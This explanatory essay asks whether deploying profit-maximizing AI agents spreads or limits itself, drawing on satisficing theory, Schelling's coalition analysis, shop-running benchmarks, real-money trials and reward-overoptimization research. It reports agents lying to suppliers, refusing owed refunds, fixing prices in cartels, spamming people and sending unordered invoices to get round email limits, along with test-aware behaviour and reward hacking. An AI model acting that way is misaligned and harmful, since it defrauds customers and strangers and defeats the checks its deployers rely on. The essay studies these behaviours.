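# Is deploying maximizing AI agents self-limiting or self-reinforcing for those who break ranks?

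## What does it mean to defect by deploying a maximizing agent?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model connected to software tools, that pursues a goal by acting on its own over many steps. Firms use agents to write code, answer customers and, in a few experiments, run whole businesses. A firm that deploys an agent has to decide whether the agent should maximize a measured goal, such as profit, growth or viewing time, or stop at a level the firm considers enough and stay within limits while getting there.

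Suppose most firms in a market limit how hard their AI agents maximize, and one firm does not. Its agents may overreach and lose it money or customers, or get it sued, and the other firms can then watch it fail and keep their own limits. Or it may earn more than the other firms and spend the difference on lower prices and more agents, until the others have to drop their limits to survive.

### Maximizing and restrained agents

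A maximizing agent is an AI agent told to push a measured goal as high as it can, with no level at which it stops. People have already put AI agents in charge of shops, and a shop shows what such a goal looks like. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which an AI model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, the agent's primary goal is to "maximize profits and your bank account balance". Only the final balance counts towards its score, and there is no sum at which the agent has done its job.

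The owner of the same shop could instead tell an agent to earn $500 a week, buy only from approved suppliers, never raise a price by more than 10% in a week, and ask before placing any order above $300. This is a restrained agent, meaning one with limits on how much it tries to achieve, what methods it uses or what resources it has. In both cases, the bank balance is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants, which presumably includes customers who come back next year. The maximizing agent optimizes that proxy much harder.

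The idea of stopping at enough goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, whose *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) described a house seller who settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and judges each offer only by whether it meets that price. Economists call this satisficing, which means searching for an option that meets an aspiration level rather than for the best one. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, in *Satisficing* (2022), surveyed more than 60 years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when people know the odds, which shopkeepers seldom do, but can be highly effective when they don't.

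Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another form of restraint, the quantilizer. It takes a range of ordinary actions, for instance the things human shopkeepers do, weighted by how often they do them. It ranks these by expected payoff and picks at random from the top few per cent. Cutting the range to its top fraction q makes each surviving action at most 1/q times as likely as before, which gives a ceiling on unintended costs:

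expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions does, on average, at most 10 times the harm of ordinary shopkeeping, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explained. A maximizer has no such limit, since it may find a profitable action that no shopkeeper would take. But the guarantee is only as good as the range of actions the agent picks from, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which running a shop week after week looks a lot like.

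A target alone is a weaker restraint than it seems. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pointed out that becoming a maximizer is an easy way for a satisficing agent to reach its target if it can rewrite itself. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected payoff, so the switch can't lower the expected payoff and may well raise it. Armstrong allowed one exception, where other agents punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer.

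A reader of the essay gave an example. Sally's target is an expected prize of 9 paperclips, and she enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10. A satisficing Sally would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizing Sally would turn it down, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. To meet her own target, Sally should therefore become a maximizer before the toss.

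Other readers objected that this depends on how one defines a satisficer. An agent that already expects to meet its target has no need to change, and one that treats overshooting as failure has a reason not to. Armstrong replied to the second point that such an agent is already a maximizer, but of a function with a ceiling. That seems right by definition, but a shop's customers would care about the ceiling. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents of roughly this kind, which aim to make the expected value of some variable equal a set target. For such an agent, a plan that brings in $900 a week on average misses a $500 target, as does one that brings in $100.

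The problem can also arise without an agent editing its own code. A shop agent with a $500 target could meet it by handing its pricing to an outside service that maximizes revenue. According to MIRI, a quantilizer may avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer falls outside the range of ordinary actions. Most deployers would have to forbid such handoffs explicitly.

This is why restraint in practice usually involves limits on means as well as ends. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, distinguish hard limits, such as permissions, fixed computing budgets and bans on outside communication, from soft ones, such as penalties for side effects or incentives to settle for a satisfactory solution. They measure how bounded an agent is by the gap between what it achieves and what an ideal agent with unrestricted resources could achieve, so restraint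 is a matter of degree.

Instructions to real shop agents also fall along a scale. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. These instructions set a minimum balance and no upper limit on profit, but they didn't tell it to maximize. The owners of Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, gave their AI manager Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Read literally, a profit of one dollar would meet that goal. But the wording alone doesn't show how far an agent would go for one more dollar, which is what matters. An agent with the goal of "a profit" and no other limits might behave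 much like a maximizer, while an agent told to maximize with a $50 budget and four approved products has little room to do so.

### Deployers, norms and defectors

The deployer is the firm or person who puts an agent to work and sets its goal. At Andon Market, the deployer is Andon Labs and the agent is Luna. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). But the two full-time workers Luna hired are formally employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026), so the company must pay them whatever Luna decides.

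The deployer may not be the developer of the underlying model, and both can contribute to a failure. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Several parties could have prevented that, including the developer, who could have built a more reliable model. But the deployer chooses whether the agent's target is "as much as possible" or "$500 a week", and the deployer gets the profit.

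A restraint norm is a shared expectation, formal or informal, that deployers will use restrained agents. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) examines the choice between joining a "self-restraining coalition" and staying out of it. Its examples include whalers who accept a catch limit and hockey players who would all wear helmets if the league required it. Such a coalition can rest on enforceable contracts, coercion or a golden rule. Restraint among AI deployers today mostly resembles the last of these. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* refers to the company's stated intention to optimize its models' responses for user benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that does users no good. One firm's intention becomes part of a norm only if other firms do the same and expect it of each other.

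A defector is a deployer who uses maximizing agents while others keep the restraint norm. Defecting doesn't necessarily break a law or a promise. For example, a shop owner who never promised to restrain the agent can legally delete the $500 line from its instructions.

The word "defect" also doesn't imply who is in the right. Schelling noted that the people holding a coalition together may be racketeers or conspirators organizing a monopoly. If all the shops in a town have told their agents to settle for comfortable margins, the first shop to undercut the others is defecting, but its lower prices probably benefit the town's shoppers.

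Defection can be hard to see. Schelling observed that some choices are necessarily public, while others, such as carrying a loaded gun, can be concealed. An agent's instructions can also be concealed. Rivals can see the shop's prices and its queue, but they may have to guess what its agent was told to do.

### Net advantage

Let x be the share of the market that has defected. The net advantage of defecting, D(x), is what a defector earns at that point minus what a restrained deployer earns:

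D(x) = M(x) − R(x)

Here M(x) is the payoff to a deployer with maximizing agents and R(x) is the payoff to one with restrained agents. Payoff means everything that reaches the deployer's accounts: sales minus refunds, spoiled stock, legal costs and so on. D(x) depends on the period measured. If a fine arrives in the fourth year, for example, D(x) can be positive over one year and negative over five.

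The definition follows Schelling, who drew two payoff curves for each situation and studied the gap between them. (His horizontal axis counts the people who restrain themselves, whereas x counts those who don't, so the curves here are reversed left to right.) The definition also uses Schelling's main simplification, that everyone is in the same position and only the numbers on each side matter. Real markets have a few very large firms and many small ones, and a very large firm's defection has a greater effect.

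The advantage of defecting can shrink or grow as defection spreads. When most whalers respect a limit, the few who ignore it find plenty of whales, but their advantage shrinks as more whalers ignore it. When shipowners jointly pay for a lighthouse, each one who drops out leaves a larger bill for the rest, so the advantage of dropping out grows.

Defection is self-limiting if its net advantage turns negative before it has spread through the market, and self-reinforcing if that advantage stays positive or grows as more deployers defect. A shrinking advantage is therefore not enough to make defection self-limiting. If a whaler who ignores the catch limit always does a little better than one who respects it, every whaler has a reason to ignore it until no whales are left.

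Two sets of invented figures for a typical shop's weekly profit show the difference. In the first market, shoppers grow suspicious of AI-run shops as they encounter more of the pushy ones, and switch to the restrained shops. The restrained shops still earn $500 a week and don't try to earn more.

| Share of market that has defected | Maximizing shop | Restrained shop | D(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (first defector) | $800 | $500 | +$300 |
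| 25% | $650 | $500 | +$150 |
| 50% | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| 75% | $350 | $500 | −$150 |

The first defector and the first few imitators do very well here. But once half the shops have defected, any other shop that defects loses money.

In the second market, maximizing shops take customers and better supplier terms from the restrained shops, which soon miss their $500 target.

| Share of market that has defected | Maximizing shop | Restrained shop | D(x) |
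|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (first defector) | $600 | $500 | +$100 |
| 25% | $560 | $440 | +$120 |
| 50% | $520 | $370 | +$150 |
| 75% | $480 | $290 | +$190 |
| 100% (last holdout) | $440 | $200 | +$240 |

The first defector gains only $100, much less than in the other market, but here defection spreads to every shop. The incentive to defect grows as more shops do it, even though everyone's profits fall. Once all the shops have defected, each earns $440, down from $500 when all were restrained, and any shop that goes back alone drops to $200. Schelling treated this pattern as a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting but all end up worse off than if none had.

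Schelling also asked how large a group must be for its members to gain from restraint even while outsiders keep defecting. With these figures, the group must make up more than three-quarters of the market, because at exactly three-quarters the restrained shops earn $440, the same as if everyone had defected.

If deployers tend to copy whatever earns more, the sign of D(x) determines which way a market drifts. An early success like the $800 in the first table is very weak evidence of where the drift ends.

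### Who bears the harm

D(x) includes only what reaches the deployer, so a maximizing agent can do a great deal of damage to others without lowering it.

Some harm falls directly on the deployer. Luna's early mistakes at Andon Market included large unnecessary orders, which Andon Labs paid for and KTVU reported within two weeks of the opening. Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that by September 2026 the shop was losing money while its staff were content. Such harm reduces M(x), so the deployer has every reason to notice it and rein the agent in.

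Other harm falls on the deployer's customers and investors. An agent might refuse refunds that customers are owed, or make the accounts look better than they are. Customers and investors can stop dealing with the deployer, so this harm does affect M(x), but only once they have noticed it and have somewhere else to go.

Third-party harm is harm to people who neither buy from the deployer nor invest in it. If the shop agent saves money by having waste dumped in the next street, the neighbours can't take their business elsewhere, because they aren't customers. The harm doesn't lower M(x) until a court, a regulator or public anger costs the deployer money. Employees are third parties in this sense too, although they can quit. Harm to a restrained rival is different because it lowers R(x), which is subtracted from M(x), and so makes defecting look better.

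Several things can lower D(x). An agent may overoptimize, pushing a proxy so far that what it stood for gets worse, which researchers have measured in the reward models used to train AI systems. A single rare failure may wipe out years of gains, customers and investors may leave, and courts and regulators may impose penalties. The extra profits can raise D(x) if the defector can reinvest them and lock customers in, and so can the losses that defection inflicts on restrained rivals. A long penalty delay, the time between the start of a profitable practice and the first serious penalty for it, also favours the defector.

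## Do agents told to maximize profit earn more than restrained ones?

A direct test would put copies of one AI model into one market, tell half of them to maximize profit and the rest to stop at a target, and compare their accounts after a year. The closest experiments each fall short of this test. Andon Labs runs a simulated market with rival agents, but tells every agent to maximize. Two trials let agents spend real money, but they also had no restrained agents for comparison. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University compared models before and after training them to win customers, but nearly all the customers were simulated.

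Maximizing agents earned a good deal in the simulations and lost money in both real-money trials. Agents that lied and colluded held the record in simulation for much of 2026, until an agent that never lied beat them by a wide margin. This is weak evidence about restraint in general, but it suggests that a deployer can forbid some of the worst methods without giving up much profit.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

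In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It searches online for wholesalers, orders stock by email, restocks the machine from a storage room and sets prices. Sales vary with price, season, weather and day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay this for more than 10 days in a row is eliminated. Some suppliers overcharge or send different goods from those they promised, deliveries arrive late, good suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers write in for refunds. Andon Labs scores only the final balance, so every refund lowers the agent's score.

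Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores them individually. TechFeed reported that in the July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. An agent could also report a rival to management. Every report got the same automated reply and no action followed, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

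The table lists nine of the models that Andon Labs tested, in rough order of release. The balances are averages over five or six runs in which the model had the location to itself, while the conduct comes from both versions of the test. The most recent figures are from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). (Anthropic makes the Claude Opus models, OpenAI the GPT models and xAI the Grok models.)

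| Model | Final balance, alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, organized a cartel |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented rival quotes, paid no refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid refunds, broke two truces |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, joined cartels, broke 11 truces |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
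| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

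Opus 4.6 seemed to profit from misconduct. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* put its balance well ahead of the $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and the $3,591 for GPT-5.2. It got 40% off from one supplier by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it had also been buying from competitors, according to Claude World. In the Arena it recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to those badly short of stock, Futurism reported.

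GPT-5.5 then beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while behaving much better. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid them all while Opus 4.7 paid none. But when each model operated without a competitor at its location, Opus 4.7 finished about $3,400 ahead, so the comparison is only weak evidence about whether restraint reduces profit.

The next Claude model, Opus 4.8, showed none of the deception of earlier Claude models and earned much less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance* (2026), but most of its losses had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supplier's "membership". It also often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did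 much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort by one level, probably because it then ran out of working memory less often.

Opus 4.8's haggling is harder to classify. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. An agent that won't invent a rival quote has one less way to get a discount, so some of that gap may be a cost of honesty.

Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported the reverse pattern. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went back to deceptive negotiation and was the only model in its Arena games to propose fixing prices. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. On Vending-Bench, it still earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran alone, and it came last in the Arena behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

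### What the misconduct was worth

The Arena games with Opus 5 give a rough estimate of how much an agent gains by withholding refunds. Over six games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, TechRepublic reported. GPT-5.6 Sol still won, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to TechFeed. If Opus 5 owed its customers about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did, it saved about $108 a game by not paying them, or around 1.5% of its final balance. Opus 4.6's own estimate of its savings from refusing refunds was somewhat higher, at hundreds of dollars over a year.

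Lying to suppliers paid better. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched the invented price, which cut the cost of each can by 26%, a significant saving for a shop that makes most of its money on the difference between wholesale and retail prices.

An agent can also get low prices honestly. Andon Labs found that the best performers tended to work steadily all year and buy cheaply, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. GPT-6 Astra apparently did this without lying, and it beat Opus 5 by more than $4,000.

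Astra and its sibling GPT-6 Sol finished closer together. Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also sold stock it had promised to withdraw. It finished $1,087 behind Astra, but Astra's score has an error margin of $1,074, so the difference could easily be luck. Astra also costs more to run, at $810 in fees for a simulated year against Sol's $104. After subtracting those fees, Astra leads by only $381. These results give little evidence that lying either raised or lowered profit.

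Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. That difference can't explain why Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5, because both balances come from the version with no rival agents to collude with. When Opus 5.5 did face rivals, it averaged $8,094. In the same games, GPT-6 Sol made $10,530 and Grok 4.7 made $7,930, although Andon Labs considered Grok's misconduct the most varied of the three.

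By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed Astra and led the table with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It identified the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought timidity explained only part of its low score.

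### Honest maximizers and restrained agents

All these models received the same instructions, so the differences between them reflect how well each model runs a shop and what it is willing to do for money. They don't show the effect of telling an agent to restrain itself. GPT-6 Astra was a maximizing agent that happened to be honest. It resembled a restrained agent only in avoiding certain methods, and its deployer hadn't told it to avoid them.

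A profit target might have made no difference, because a target restrains an agent only if the agent can reach it. The leading machine, Gemini 4 Carbon's, gained about $307 a week over the year. An agent told to stop at $500 a week would never have reached that target, so it would have kept trying to earn more all year, like the others.

Limits on methods would be easier to test. The existing scores don't show how such limits affect profit, but Andon Labs could run Opus 5 twice, once with its usual instructions and once with two more lines telling it to quote only real prices and pay valid refunds. The difference in final balance would be the cost of those limits for that model. The extra lines would probably change its conduct, because in another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model, according to TechRepublic.

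The simulated market also punishes cheating unusually little. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest product, so a shop with a bad reputation can keep them by cutting prices. There are no courts, and management ignores every report. In one run, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails and concluded that doing so would save money. Cheats in a real market may face some penalty, but how large it is, how soon it comes and how much real firms lose when customers find out are separate questions. If cheats gain so little over honest agents in a market with almost no punishment, they would presumably do worse in one with more.

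There is some evidence that agents also hold back because they expect punishment. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 usually turned down unethical schemes because it expected bad consequences, and in one case it avoided collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". Older Claude models tended to give ethical reasons. An agent that behaves well to avoid punishment might stop once it learns that nobody is checking.

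Two other features of the test make its results hard to apply to real shops. Each agent has only one machine and can't spend its profits on more, so the test misses any advantage that comes from expanding. Many of the models also suspect that they are in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. The same suspicion seems to have made Fable 5.2 overcautious. In a real shop, a model might be more honest or trade more boldly than it did in the test.

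### Trials with real money

Agents in the real world have had much less success. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each got a computer, a bank account with $300 and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." In 72 hours, they attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites and no customers, and their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. Their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, and Bottleneck Labs spent about another $2,800 on model fees.

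The agents sent 2,797 emails. One agent, using Grok 4.5, collected 373 addresses from a public thread where people were looking for work, and sent them offers of a free CV check and a paid rewrite. Some recipients asked it to stop, and one complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. The emails harmed third parties, but the agent faced almost no consequences until the email services began to limit its account.

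The agents then looked for a way around the limits. An agent using Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had been emailing people offers to audit their software. When its email was blocked, it found that the payments company Stripe emails every invoice to the recipient, so it sent strangers 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, for work they had never ordered. It considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that an invoice was a legitimate sales technique. Together with a few smaller invoices from the Grok agent, these totaled $12,431.

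Bottleneck Labs halted the agents and cancelled the invoices once it saw the complaints, so the zero revenue is weaker evidence than it seems. If one stranger had paid a $599 invoice by mistake, that would have more than covered the seven agents' combined loss of $360, excluding model fees. Agents with this instruction soon turned to something close to billing fraud, but the trial doesn't establish whether it would have been profitable.

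It also shows that an agent told to maximize may not act like a maximizer. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one for more than 40 hours straight. Another, using GPT-5.6 Sol, offered to fix people's web pages and sent only 20 messages before trying something else.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) tests the same ability by having agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit with real customers. By December 2026, all 15 of these businesses had lost money.

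| Developer of the model | Businesses | Sales | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | $1,013 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | $447 |
| Google | 5 | 1 | $1,282 |

All 15 agents lost money, so each would have done better to spend nothing. The largest loss was $503, at a business selling same-day funeral programmes, which made two sales. The smallest was $18, at a business that sold nothing. OpenAI's models lost the least because they spent the least. They made no sales, so their loss equalled their spending. The other two groups had some sales, so they must have spent more than they lost. The Anthropic models were clearly better at finding customers than OpenAI's, but they still lost more than twice as much.

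A cautious agent would have lost less money in both trials, but this is weak evidence about the net advantage of defecting. The agents failed because they had no customers, and an agent with a modest target and strict limits would have had none either. An AI agent can do much better when it starts with a location and people who walk past it. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that the vending machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that it had become boring, and he doubted that humans could do much better. Petersson has an obvious interest in saying so, and the staff of an AI company are probably more patient with an AI shopkeeper than most people. Still, his account is consistent with the simulations, where the agents also start with a machine in place and customers who come to it.

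### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to comparing a maximizer with a non-maximizer. They trained copies of two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They then compared the trained copies with the original models.

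For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions of its message. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments, to help it learn which parts of a pitch had worked. They trained on 1,024 items per task and tested on another 1,024.

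To measure the gain, they had the trained and untrained copies compete for the same audience. A rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference. To measure the harm, they had a larger model, GPT-4o, check each message for false claims and other problems, and they validated those checks against human judgements. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harm measured | Before | After |
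|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

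The trained copies won more often in every row, and in five of the six they made more false claims, even though El and Zou had told them to remain truthful. They also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more on social media.

Some of the increases sound larger than they are. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, but from a base of 1.66%, so more than 95% of its posts still contained none. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deceptive marketing figure from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

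The bigger question is whether the false claims produced the gains, and mostly they can't have. After text feedback, Llama's win rate in sales was 5.9 points above an even split, while only 0.3% more of its pitches misrepresented the product. Even if every one of those extra pitches won a customer it would otherwise have lost, they would account for about a twentieth of the gain. The same rough sum for Qwen on social media comes to about two-fifths, which is a lot more, though still less than half. (GPT-4o may have missed milder exaggerations, which would raise both figures.)

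Two other results suggest that false claims are more a by-product of training for approval than the main source of its success. Qwen's largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57.1% with rejection fine-tuning, came with a sales gain of only 0.08 points. Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation in them fell, by 14.7% with one training method and 28.9% with the other. A deployer who checked each pitch and threw out the false ones would probably keep most of the extra sales.

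El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on real people, who saw pairs of product descriptions and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained copy's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is very close to the simulated result and very unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that optimizing for sales works on humans. However, the participants weren't spending their own money, and nobody ended up with a product that didn't match its description. With no returns or bad reviews, the experiment measures the advantage of defecting before any penalty.

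Taken at face value, that advantage is considerable. If two shops split a market 520 to 405, the one with the trained agent makes 28% more sales than the other. But the audience had to choose one of the two messages, so the trained agent could gain only what the other lost. When El and Zou set the two kinds of trained model against each other, they came out nearly even on average, with the models trained on text feedback ahead by 0.2 points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media. A rival who trains its own agent can therefore expect to win back roughly the sales it lost, and customers then get slightly more false claims from both shops.

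## When does harder optimization start to hurt the firm that does it?

Harder optimization starts to hurt a firm when its agent raises the measured score in ways that lower the firm's profit. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to maximize the shop's average customer rating. At first the agent answers complaints faster and stocks better snacks, which raises both the rating and profit. Once it runs out of such improvements, it can still raise the rating by giving snacks away, but this lowers profit.

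If harder optimization eventually hurts the firm that does it, defection could be self-limiting, because the firms that optimize hardest would suffer first. But a firm with plenty of data and money can optimize harder before reaching that point. If the score the agent maximizes closely tracks the firm's profit, there may be no such point, even when the agent does a lot of damage to other people.

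### Why the gain turns into a loss

Researchers have measured this effect most carefully in reward models. A reward model is an AI model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. AI companies train chatbots to score highly on this proxy for human judgement because asking people about every answer would cost too much.

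Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. A chatbot writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Picking from 1,000 answers is harder optimization than picking from 10.

Part of the winning answer's score is luck. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the effect for a simple case, where the score is the true quality plus an independent random error. If both follow a bell curve and vary equally, half of any rise in the score is a real improvement. The firm gains less than the score suggests, but it still gains,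 so this kind of error can't make the true quality fall.

The fall comes when optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, longer answers in the training data are always better, so the reward model learns to favour length. Mild optimization leads the chatbot to give fuller answers, which people like, but strong optimization makes it ramble, and the answers get worse while the score keeps rising.

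To measure the whole curve without paying for a huge number of human judgements, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized models from the GPT-3 family against those. True quality rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

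reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself by repeatedly training it towards higher-scoring answers. R is the gain in true quality over the starting model. The distance d is how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. α is how quickly the first steps improve true quality, and β is how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce the gain.

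With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives these gains:

| Distance from the starting model, d | Gain in true quality, R |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The gain peaks at d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the firm would have done better to leave the model alone. The curve is quite flat near the peak, so a defector loses little by going slightly too far. A firm that stops at d = 4 or overshoots to d = 6 still gets 96% of the maximum gain.

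These values of α and β are only illustrative. To reach d = 5 by best-of-n sampling, a firm would have to choose from about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues tried at most 60,000, which gives d = 3.2. Reinforcement learning can take a model much further. Its curve also falls more slowly after the peak, and the whole gain is lost at about 2.7 times the peak's d, compared with twice the peak's d for best-of-n.

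Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that true quality peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is weak evidence because it covers only two sizes, but it doesn't suggest that quality starts to fall sooner in more capable models.

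The problem extends beyond reward models. Many newer systems learn from programs that check the final answer to a maths problem or run tests on code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a checker gives the same score to a model that solves the problem and one that guesses the answer and invents the reasoning.

### How a firm can avoid the fall

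Optimizing a flawed proxy harder doesn't always make the results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that overrates every answer by the same amount. The score still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one never does harm.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and some similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In practice, it can also stay roughly flat. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy score climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 during training while its true score stayed near zero. A firm with such a model has wasted its training budget, but its product is no worse than before.

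A single turning point is good for the firm, which can stop optimizing there. Khalaf and colleagues built a procedure that finds this point from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The firm still has to measure what it really wants, but only for the sample.

Some methods can also prevent this fall in quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They judged each answer by its lowest score, or subtracted points when the five disagreed. Even with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, quality didn't fall when best-of-n sampling chose from as many as 12,500 answers, and the final quality was up to about 75% better than with a single reward model. Reinforcement learning also needed a small penalty for straying from the starting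 model to avoid the fall. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presented a version of best-of-n sampling whose performance provably doesn't fall as the number of answers grows.

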